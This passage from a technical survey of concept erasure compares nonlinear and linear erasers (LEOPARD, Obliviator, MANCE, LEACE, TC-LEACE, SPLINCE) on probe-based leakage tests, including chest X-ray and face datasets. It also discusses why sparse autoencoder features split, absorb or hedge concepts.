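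A second approach is to train a nonlinear probe and then edit each representation so that the probe can no longer predict the concept. *Shielded Representations* (2023) introduced one such method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). The gradient of the probe's output shows which small change to a representation would affect the prediction most. IGBP moves each representation along its own gradient towards the boundary where the probe assigns both groups equal probability, then trains a new probe and repeats. If the probe is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and each step is the same projection that INLP uses.

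A third approach makes the groups' whole distributions match, rather than just their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with a method called LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are random members of one group, b and b′ are random members of the other, and k is a kernel that equals 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the groups have the same distribution, pairs from different groups are as similar on average as pairs from the same group, so the MMD is zero. With LEOPARD's kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same.

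In the earlier example, group A is at −1 and +1 and group B is at 0, so their averages are equal. With a kernel of width 1, the average similarity is about 0.57 within A, 1 within B and 0.61 between them. MMD² is then 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35, which reveals a difference that comparing the averages would miss. LEOPARD worked best when the researchers applied LEACE first, because approximately matching the distributions can leave a small difference between the averages that a linear probe would find.

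*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) replaces the projection with an encoder, a neural network that rewrites the representation. Its method, Obliviator, trains the encoder to reduce a kernel-based measure of the dependence between its output and Z. If task labels are available, another term in the training objective helps preserve information about Y. Too much initial training can make erasure worse, because the encoder may learn representations so intricate that the smooth functions behind the measure no longer detect Z well.

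The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also trains an encoder, e, but adds a decoder, d, that has to reconstruct X from the encoder's output and the true value of Z. Training minimises

‖X − d(e(X), Z)‖² + λ · dependence(e(X), Z)

where λ sets the weight on erasure. Because the decoder receives Z separately, the encoder doesn't need to pass it on for the reconstruction to succeed. The paper proves that if the reconstruction is perfect and the encoder's output is completely independent of Z, then no function can recover Z from that output, which also keeps as much other information about X as any independent output could.

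Actual training only approximates these two conditions. The proof also assumes that everything in X other than Z is independent of Z, but gender and occupation, for example, are correlated. In a simulation, the researchers gradually increased the overlap between the concept and one of three other hidden factors. A nonlinear probe for the concept stayed at chance throughout, but as the overlap grew, the encoder's output lost more information about the overlapping factor while keeping information about the other two.

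The table compares these methods on BERT's representations of Bias in Bios. Always guessing the more common gender is 53.5% accurate on the version of the data that Saillenfest and Lemberger used, and 53.7% on the other. FaRM and KRaM are earlier neural-network erasers.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
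| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEACE + LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without task labels | about 56% | about 56% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
| Obliviator, with task labels | about 56% | about 61% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |
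| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% | *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* |

All of these methods bring gender accuracy close to chance, and they differ mainly in how much occupation information they keep. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable because they used neural-network probes of different designs. The encoder and decoder did less well on some other models. On representations from a version of LLaMA, for example, gender accuracy was still about 63% when occupation accuracy was about 81%.

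### Keeping edits close to real representations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, return to defeating one probe after another, but restrict where each edit can move a representation. They assume that the representations of real inputs occupy a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that moving a representation out of this region damages other information.

For each representation, MANCE finds the nearest representations of real inputs and calculates the main directions in which they vary. It takes the gradient of a nonlinear probe, keeps only the part that lies along those directions, and favours the directions with more variation. It then removes some of the representation's component along the resulting direction, û:

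x′ = x − λ(x·û)û

This is ordinary projection at partial strength, with a different direction for every input. The parameter λ limits the move to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. The process repeats many times, with a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another quick edit that reduces differences in how the two groups vary around their averages.

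The researchers tried to erase each of three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety) from 13 language models, giving 39 combinations of model and concept. For each combination, they also measured a control concept that the edit should preserve, such as occupation when erasing gender. The table shows how far a new neural-network probe's accuracy on the erased concept exceeded guessing, with accuracy on the control allowed to fall by at most 3 percentage points. Each method's average covers only the combinations where it stayed within that limit. MANCE++ did so in 37 of the 39.

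| Method | Average accuracy above guessing | Combinations within 0.5 points of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 points | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 points | 7 |
| IGBP | 9.4 points | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 points | 13 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 points | 32 |

The restriction to the manifold seems to matter. A version without it, which took steps of similar size in any direction, left an average of 9.8 points and stayed within the limit in only 30 combinations.

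Some concepts are also harder to erase than others. Linear methods were enough to erase sycophancy, while gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove without lowering control accuracy. When control accuracy could fall by at most 1 point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 3 of the 13 models. With a limit of 5 points, it did so in 12. Obliviator did not reach chance in any model under either limit.

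Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that these results show only what one kind of probe could recover and do not guarantee that the concept is gone. MANCE uses small neural networks to decide what to erase, and the final probe is also a small neural network. A different kind of probe might find information that both miss.

### What a failed probe can establish

A probe that beats guessing on new examples proves that the information is there, but a probe that fails shows only that this kind of probe couldn't read the information with that amount of training data.

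*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tested three kinds of probe on each of its edited datasets: a neural network, a support vector machine that draws curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples. In a dataset of tweets with the author's dialect erased, where guessing is 50.1% accurate, the neural network scored 52.9%, the support vector machine 56.0% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. Testing only the neural network would have missed most of the recoverable information. But in a second dataset of tweets the neural network did best, at 64.1% against 63.1% for guessing, so researchers can't rely on one kind of probe.

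Whether a probe can still read a concept also depends on the probe's training and size. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a concept seemed to be hidden from one neural network, yet others with the same design could often still extract it. The researchers who developed the encoder and decoder therefore trained each neural-network probe three times from different starting points and reported the highest accuracy. Their main probe had five hidden layers. They warn that the single-hidden-layer networks common in earlier research can make an erasure look more complete than it is.

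Researchers can test for leftover information without choosing a classifier. In a permutation test, they measure the dependence between the representations and the concept, then shuffle the concept labels many times to see how much dependence arises by chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* applied this test to the first tweet dataset, using 20 separate samples of each size. Before erasure, the test detected dependence in every sample, even those with only 1,000 tweets. After erasure, it detected dependence in none of the 1,000-tweet samples, 4 of the 2,000-tweet samples and 13 of the 5,000-tweet samples. The edit had made the dialect information much weaker but had not eliminated it.

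An attacker may also know how the edit works. In a separate experiment on toxicity in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the same researchers compared edits that convert representations of toxic text into non-toxic ones. After an edit that matches the averages and spread of the two groups, new probes could predict whether the original text had been toxic with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before the edit and 50% for guessing. This edit is reversible, so it discards no information. When the researchers reversed it and trained probes again, accuracy rose to 84.9%. The encoder and decoder seemed at first to hide toxicity less well, with a probe accuracy of 77.1%, but their edit has no exact inverse, so that figure stayed the same.

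A failed probe is most informative when it resembles the method someone would use to recover the concept. If a hospital wants to stop its partners from detecting a concept with ordinary classifiers trained on shared representations, it can be fairly confident in the edit when several kinds of strong probe fail, each with as much data as a partner could collect. Those failures are much weaker evidence that no function could recover the concept. *LEACE* gives the extreme example of a representation that could in principle contain a concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe could read without the key.

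## What if the deleted concept is correlated with the task?

Doctors treat some cases of pneumothorax with a chest tube, so a representation that reveals the diagnosis also gives a clue to who has a tube. An eraser that removes everything correlated with the tube will therefore remove some information about the diagnosis. As He and colleagues prove, when the task label Y is correlated with the deleted concept Z, any edit that hides Z from linear probes across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for Y or leave Z readable among inputs that share a task label.

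### Two sources of covariance

For a concept with two values, equal group averages are equivalent to zero covariance between X and Z, which is the condition that LEACE enforces. If Y also has two values, 0 and 1, the covariance splits into three terms:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of inputs with Y = 1. Within each task class, c is the covariance between X and Z, ρ is the share of inputs that have the concept, and μ is the average representation. The first two terms measure how X and Z vary together among inputs with the same task label. The last term arises because X predicts Y, and Y is correlated with Z.

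Suppose the two task classes are equally common, and Z is present in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0. A score averages 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0 and contains no other information about Z, so c₀ and c₁ are zero. Its covariance with Z is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.15. One way to bring this to zero is to make the class averages equal, which destroys the score as a linear predictor of the task. The alternative is to create an opposite covariance within the classes, for example by subtracting 0.6 from the score of every input with Z:

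| Task class | Concept | Share of inputs | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Absent | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Present | 10% | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0 | Absent | 40% | 0 | 0 |

Inputs with and without Z now both average 0.2, so the score satisfies linear guardedness. But the score is 0.6 lower for inputs with Z than for others in the same class, so anyone who knows the task label can use the score to predict Z. The edit added this information about Z. It also made the score a worse predictor of the task, because the averages of the two largest groups are now 0.4 apart instead of 1.

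Creating this offset requires some way to tell which inputs have Z. LEACE edits each input using X alone, so it can create the offset only if X already contains information about Z within the classes. If X contains none, LEACE has to destroy the linear task signal.

### Why the conflict is unavoidable

The general proof takes a few lines. Suppose a linear score averages g₁ in class 1 and g₀ in class 0, whether or not Z is present. Among inputs with Z = z, its average is

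g₀ + P(Y = 1 | Z = z)(g₁ − g₀)

The averages with and without Z therefore differ by β(g₁ − g₀), where β is the share of inputs with Z that have Y = 1, minus the same share for inputs without Z. In the example, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Global linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so if β is not zero, g₁ must equal g₀. The score then has the same average in both task classes.

Nonlinear erasure faces the same conflict. If the edited representation is completely independent of Z, any score computed from it that is also independent of Z within each task class must be independent of Y, and therefore useless for the task. He and colleagues note that this is the known incompatibility in fair classification between independence (the score is unrelated to the group) and separation (the score is unrelated to the group among people with the same true label).

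When Y and Z are uncorrelated, an edit can satisfy both conditions, but erasing Z globally still does not guarantee that Z is erased within each class. For example, if Y and Z are separate coin flips and the edited representation records only whether they match, the representation alone gives no information about Z, but anyone who also knows Y can work out Z exactly. LEACE can leave a similar gap because it removes at most one direction for a two-valued concept. If the two task classes encode Z along different directions, some of the signal survives in at least one class.

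### Imputation and conditional leakage

Someone who knows a patient has pneumothorax (Y) can guess that the patient has a chest tube (Z) without seeing any representation. This is what He and colleagues call imputation. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is whatever the representation reveals about Z beyond what Y already does. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls imputation "fundamental leakage", because nobody can permit a task and also hide what its answer implies.

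The imputation ceiling, the highest AUROC that imputation can achieve, is 0.5 + |β|/2. In the worked example, it is 0.8. If one random input has Z and another doesn't, the task label ranks them correctly when the first is in class 1 and the second is in class 0, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Their labels tie 32% of the time, and ties count half, which adds 16% for a total of 80%.

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues calculate an attacker's AUROC separately within each task class and average the results, giving more weight to classes with more pairs to compare. If the representation contains no information about the deleted concept beyond what the task label provides, this conditional AUROC is 0.5 for every attacker.

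An ordinary AUROC above the ceiling also proves conditional leakage, but one below the ceiling does not rule it out, because ordinary AUROC mixes comparisons within task classes with comparisons between them. An edit can lower the overall figure by making the attacker worse at comparisons between classes, while leaving Z easy to read within each class.

Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) relied on a comparison of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*. They trained an image encoder with a separate LEACE projection for each task class, refitted the projections every five passes through the training data, and used a predicted task label to choose between them. On photographs of faces, with smiling as the task and gender as the concept, an attacker who saw the representation guessed gender with 54.8% accuracy. The best guess from the smile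 label alone is right 58.0% of the time, so they concluded that the representation revealed no more about gender than the task prediction did. But a second attacker, who saw only the model's smile predictions, reached 57.4%. Those predictions came from the same representation, so the first attacker evidently missed some information about gender that the representation contained.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

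He and colleagues tested the distinction on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a chest tube appears in 1,423, and 1,253 show both. About 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, which makes β about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886. The main representations came from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The researchers fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third.

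The edited representations passed two common audits but still revealed a substantial amount about who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which LEACE guarantees on that data. An attacker who didn't know the diagnosis reached 0.804 on new patients, which is below the ceiling and might wrongly convince a custodian that the representation reveals nothing beyond the diagnosis. When the attacker also knew the diagnosis, the conditional AUROC was 0.771. Chance variation does not explain this result, because attackers trained on shuffled tube labels seldom exceeded 0.578.

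Most of this leakage was nonlinear. LEACE lowered the conditional AUROC from 0.822 to 0.606 for an attacker restricted to logistic regression, but only from 0.870 to 0.771 for an attacker who could choose between logistic regression and a small neural network.

LEACE also made pneumothorax harder to detect, lowering a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. The loss followed the same pattern as in the worked example. The classifier's AUROC for distinguishing images with both a pneumothorax and a tube from images with neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. For pneumothorax without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. Comparisons between an image with a tube and one without accounted for 73% of the total loss.

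This part of the cost is predictable before the edit. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the task classes are Δ standard deviations apart among inputs with the same value of Z. For positive β, the AUROC for comparing inputs that have both Y and Z with inputs that have neither falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.6, it falls from 0.92 to 0.71. These comparisons make up 64% of all pairs in the worked example, and the AUROC for the task as a whole falls from 0.92 to 0.79. For the X-rays, a prediction based only on the original representations put the loss from comparisons across tube status at 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. The prediction was too high because linear guardedness held only approximately for new patients.

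A neural network's AUROC for pneumothorax fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897. Its pneumothorax score still ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.569 for the linear classifier's score. LEACE had stopped linear classifiers from using the correlation between diagnosis and treatment, but nonlinear classifiers could still use it.

A method that uses Z to edit each input can make conditional leakage worse. Earlier researchers proposed protecting chest X-ray representations by orthogonalisation, which calculates how far the average representation shifts with Z and subtracts that shift from every input that has Z. This is the same operation as subtracting 0.6 in the worked example. Orthogonalisation raised a neural-network attacker's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO representations, and from 0.803 to 0.946 on those from BiomedCLIP, another medical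 network.

### Erasing within each task class

If the permitted task already allows imputation, an eraser can leave that part of the covariance alone and remove only the part within the task classes. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), introduced by He and colleagues, does this. It uses LEACE's formula but projects out the whitened c₀ and c₁, which span up to two directions, instead of the single direction correlated with Z overall. This is equivalent to applying LEACE to two concepts, one for each task class, where each concept equals Z minus its class average within that class and zero in the other.

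Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both Y and Z. The result is a single transformation that applies to every input, so a hospital does not need to know or predict a new patient's diagnosis to use it. On the fitting data, the remaining covariance between the representation and Z is exactly what the task signal implies:

Cov(X′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(X′, Y)

The table compares the edits on the RAD-DINO representations, with every figure an AUROC.

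| Measurement | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, conditional, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 while leaving conditional leakage about the same. Some of this gain may come from chest tubes, a known shortcut for detecting pneumothorax that TC-LEACE lets the classifier use. The shortcut does not explain the whole gain, because TC-LEACE also outperformed LEACE by 0.046 on images without tubes. If leakage is measured without accounting for the diagnosis, TC-LEACE scores worse than LEACE, at 0.857 against 0.804, because the measure then includes what the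 diagnosis itself reveals about tubes, which TC-LEACE is meant to permit.

TC-LEACE did not achieve linear guardedness within each class for new patients. Few patients have a tube but no pneumothorax, so the method had only about 100 examples to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from. When the researchers fitted it on the same images they released, the linear attacker's AUROC fell to 0.502 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with it. With LEACE fitted the same way, the AUROCs were 0.564 and 0.530. A neural network still reached a conditional AUROC of 0.655 after TC-LEACE, so a hospital worried about nonlinear attackers would need to use a different eraser or restrict access to the data.

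### Other concepts and datasets

To see whether the results depended on chest tubes, He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They tested 85 pairs, with one attribute as the task and the other as the concept, on representations from four general-purpose image networks. After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for every pair. On photographs of new people, a linear attacker averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image network, and a neural-network attacker averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The average conditional AUROC was between 0.860 and 0.900, so LEACE left more than 90% of the original advantage over chance.

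The benefit of TC-LEACE was less clear. Before the main experiment, the researchers predicted that it would reduce the linear classifier's loss, measured by comparing inputs with and without Z and averaged over all 85 pairs. This loss was 0.011 to 0.014 with LEACE and 0.004 to 0.007 with TC-LEACE. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the twelve tests in the analysis (p-values of 0.056 to 0.109), so the prediction failed by the researchers' own criterion.

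Most of the pairs were only weakly correlated, so there was little loss to recover. In the most strongly correlated third, TC-LEACE recovered about two thirds of the loss. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it removes a second direction. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes mainly from strongly correlated tasks, and the chest X-rays are the only realistic data release the researchers tested.

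*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) provides independent evidence of conditional leakage. Pont and Garth applied LEACE to four datasets and trained a separate linear probe for Z within each task class. They also measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest task accuracy among the four combinations of task class and concept. Leakage in the table ranges from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect prediction). After LEACE, a linear probe trained on all classes together scored below 10 on every dataset.

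| Task and concept | Leakage within classes, before → after | Worst-group accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds; background | 86 → 72 | 56.5% → 13.7% |
| Surgeons or nurses; gender | 99 → 95 | 78.8% → 59.5% |
| Tweets that mention another user; dialect | 62 → 38 | 39.2% → 50.5% |
| Toxic comments; mentions of gender or sexual orientation | 52 → 33 | 53.3% → 52.6% |

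The surgeons and nurses come from Bias in Bios. Within each occupation, a linear probe could identify gender almost as well after LEACE as before.

Pont and Garth's linear probes detected far more leakage here than He and colleagues' linear attacker did. One likely reason is that Pont and Garth trained a separate probe for each class, so each could use its own direction. He and colleagues' attacker was given the task label but had to use the same direction in both classes. Anyone who knows the labels can easily train separate probes, so the single-direction test may understate the linear leakage.

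Pont and Garth's own method first uses a small neural network to rearrange the representation so that erasing Z removes less information about Y. Applying LEACE afterwards gave worst-group accuracies of 74.5% for the birds and 81.6% for the biographies, much higher than with LEACE alone. Compared with LEACE alone, leakage within the classes fell from 72 to 61 for the birds, from 38 to 30 for the tweets and from 33 to 10 for the toxic comments, but it did not improve for the biographies (96 instead of 95). A nonlinear probe trained on all the biographies together scored 99, about the same as with no edit.

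### Preserving the covariance with the task

Another approach keeps the global target but forbids the eraser to weaken the linear task signal. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduced SPLINCE, the projection P that changes the representations least while satisfying two constraints:

P Cov(X, Z) = 0

P Cov(X, Y) = Cov(X, Y)

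The first is the condition for linear guardedness, and the second keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged. Both can hold as long as the directions correlated with Y and Z differ.

For example, suppose that after whitening, the concept direction Z lies along (1, 0) and the task direction Y along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE maps a point (a, b) to (0, b), which shortens the task direction to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE maps (a, b) to (0.75b, b), which also sends the concept direction to zero but leaves the task direction unchanged.

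Both results depend only on b, so SPLINCE keeps no information that LEACE removes. A linear classifier retrained on either version can rescale b and make the same predictions. Holstege and colleagues prove this for any two projections that remove the same directions, provided the classifier trains without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and its loss has a single minimum. The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters if training includes such a penalty, or if the later layers stay fixed and still rely on the original task direction.

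The researchers tested the first case on the Bias in Bios dataset. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish professors from other people, erased gender, and retrained the last layer with a penalty. They varied the correlation between gender and profession in the training data but removed it from the test data. As the correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE in overall and worst-group accuracy. The same happened when they took a classifier of toxic comments in English, German and French and erased the concept of which language a comment was in.

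For the second case, they edited the last layer of Llama language models without retraining. They gave the models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, high for "plumber", and a factual score, high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to erase the stereotype and keep the fact. The table shows how much a one-point increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect.

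| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both edits removed most of the stereotype's effect, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect. But in Llama 2, SPLINCE made the factual effect considerably stronger than before the edit, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve the model's behaviour. In a second test, the models had to identify which of two professions a pronoun referred to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of three Llama models, especially when the correct answer went against the stereotype.

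Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and that it can distort representations because it prioritizes preserving the task covariance over keeping the edit small. They also lack a theory of when it should outperform LEACE. Pont and Garth retrained classifiers with a penalty and found almost identical worst-group accuracy for the two methods, including 13.7% for both on the birds.

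SPLINCE is also subject to the conflict between global and conditional guardedness. It keeps the gap between the task classes and sets the global covariance with Z to zero, so when Y and Z are correlated, it must leave an opposite covariance within at least one class. On the chest X-rays, the results for retrained linear classifiers and attackers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

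### The limits of perfect erasure

A nonlinear eraser could aim for a representation X′ that is completely independent of Z. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much other information such a representation can keep:

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z)

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits the edited representation reveals about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known.

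Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two that occur only with the concept and two that occur only without it. Identifying one of the four takes two bits. One of those bits is Z, whether the concept is present, so an edit that removes Z can keep at most one bit. It can keep that bit by pairing each representation from one group with one from the other and giving both members of a pair the same output. The output then identifies the input's pair but not its group.

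This works because the two groups have the same set of probabilities. If one group splits 50/50 between its two representations and the other 90/10, no one-to-one pairing makes the groups look alike. The eraser has to map some inputs at random, which loses more information. For example, it could make the second group's outputs split 50/50 by sending the common representation to one output with probability 5/9 and to the other with probability 4/9. The edit would then keep about 0.55 bits on average, compared with a bound of 0.73.

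On synthetic data with matching groups, the paper's method reached the bound. It hid gender in word embeddings and religion in GPT-4's text embeddings better than earlier nonlinear methods, while keeping a similar amount of other information. The theory assumes a finite set of possible representations with known probabilities, and that no representation occurs in both groups. For the real embeddings, the probabilities had to be estimated from samples.

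The bound counts every bit equally, so it does not show how well the edited representation can still perform the task. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) gives a limit on that performance. If X′ is independent of Z, a yes-or-no classifier that uses only X′ must answer yes for the same share r of inputs with Z as without it. In the worked example, the correct answer is yes for 80% of inputs with Z and 20% of those without, so the error rates are at least |0.8 − r| and |r − 0.2|. These add up to at least 0.6, so at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more. In general, the higher error rate is at least half the difference between the groups' true rates of yes answers. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) restates this limit and points to the alternative of requiring equal error rates in both groups, which a perfect classifier can satisfy even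 when the true rates differ.

### When permitted inference is unwanted

TC-LEACE assumes that whatever the task label reveals is acceptable, but people who agree to share that label may not realise what it implies. In a dataset of faces that Stadler and colleagues studied, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with "male". Someone who agrees to let a service rate their attractiveness may therefore also help it guess their gender, which could lead to discrimination. The labels may also be unfair. If the task label Y records past hiring decisions that discriminated against women, conditioning on Y treats the effects of that discrimination as permitted.

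Global erasure also makes more sense when the representations have no single purpose. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* considers a company that distributes representations to many customers and cannot know how each will use them. An edit that removes Z within the classes of one task may not remove it within the classes of another.

No edit can keep a model's representation very useful for a task while ensuring that it reveals no more about any other attribute than the task label does. Stadler and colleagues prove this for tasks in which the correct label is always at least slightly uncertain, such as judging whether someone is smiling. The better the representation predicts the task label, the more it must reveal about some other attribute beyond what the label reveals. In their experiments, each time they trained a network to hide the attribute that leaked most, another remained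 exposed. The theorem does not rule out hiding a single attribute, provided someone chooses which one to hide.

If even permitted inference about that attribute is unacceptable, linear erasure is not enough. After LEACE, the neural network's pneumothorax score still ranked patients by whether they had a chest tube. Making the representation fully independent of the attribute would prevent this inference, but it would cause many errors when the correlation is strong. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Any yes-or-no diagnosis based only on a representation fully independent of the tube would therefore be wrong for at least 38% of the images in one of those two groups.

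## Do sparse autoencoder features isolate a concept well enough to delete it?

LEACE and similar methods need examples labelled with the concept they erase, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features without labels. If one of those features captured all of a concept and nothing else, setting it to zero would delete only that concept. But SAEs are trained only to reconstruct the model's representations accurately using few active features, which can split one concept across several features or combine several concepts in one.

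### One concept in several features

In a larger dictionary, a feature for a broad concept often splits into narrower ones, so that "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". Researchers call this feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* by looking for features that track a word's first letter, which is always known. They used Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma language models. One of these SAEs had two features for words beginning with L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. Zeroing only the lowercase feature would leave the concept in place for capitalised words.

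To find such splits, the researchers trained a probe on the most useful feature, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the concept. A second feature clearly improved the probe for L but added little for N. Splitting is manageable because someone who finds all the features for a concept can delete them together.

Another SAE showed a more troublesome pattern. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and identified such words with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most S words but not on "short", where a different feature that responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants was active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the narrow feature has taken over part of the broad concept.

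This happens because training penalises activity. As in the earlier example of a three-feature dictionary, one feature that points between two directions can replace two separate features at a lower total activity. If the "short" feature also points partly along the "starts with S" direction, it can reproduce the word without the "starts with S" feature. The copy is just as accurate, because "short" always starts with S, and the penalty is smaller, so training favours switching that feature off for this word. If the two concepts sometimes occurred apart, the merged feature would make errors.

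A simulation confirmed this explanation. The researchers generated data from four known concepts and trained an SAE with four features on it. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. The researchers then made one concept occur only alongside another. The narrower concept's feature now pointed along both concepts' directions, and the broader concept's feature switched off whenever the narrower concept was present.

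They also tested whether the language model depended on the absorbed part. The "short" feature points about a fifth as much as the main feature does along the direction that a linear probe uses for "starts with S". But it is about five times as active on the word "short" as the main feature is on other words, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it did far more than ablating any other feature to stop the model from naming the word's first letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature before ablating it. An engineer who deleted only the feature named "starts with S" would therefore change nothing for this word.

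Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure counts only cases where the main features are completely off and a single other feature dominates, so it probably undercounts absorption. The experiments covered spelling, not gender, but a feature for "mother" could plausibly absorb part of a gender feature, because "mother" implies a gender much as "short" implies a first letter.

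Some features have the right direction for a concept but are never active when that concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) matched features to concepts by direction in a simulation with known concepts, then ablated each matched feature. This fault affected 2 of the 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Ablating these features had no effect on the concept. Anyone who names a feature by its direction therefore also needs to check when it is active.

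### Several concepts in one feature

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes another problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When the dictionary is too small to give a concept its own feature, training mixes part of that concept into the features of correlated concepts.

Suppose a dictionary has a single feature and the data has two concepts, A and B, along perpendicular directions of length 1. A appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with B in another 10%, and B never appears alone. A feature that points exactly along A copies the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the feature 17 degrees towards B adds a small error in the first group but reduces the error in the second by more, and the average falls to 0.07. The best feature for copying the data is therefore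 a mixture of A and B, and Chanin and colleagues found that penalising activity doesn't change this. Zeroing the feature named A would also remove some of B.

Hedging also happens when concepts tend not to occur together. In another simulation, B was less likely when A was present, and the feature for A picked up a small negative component of B. Zeroing such a feature would push the representation slightly towards B.

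To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 features to each, and continued training. The original features shifted more along the new features' directions than along random ones, which suggests that they had contained parts of the concepts that the new features now represented. The shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it still occurred in the largest, which had 65,536.

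| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A broad concept divides into narrower features | A narrow feature takes over a broad concept in some cases | A feature mixes in part of a correlated concept |
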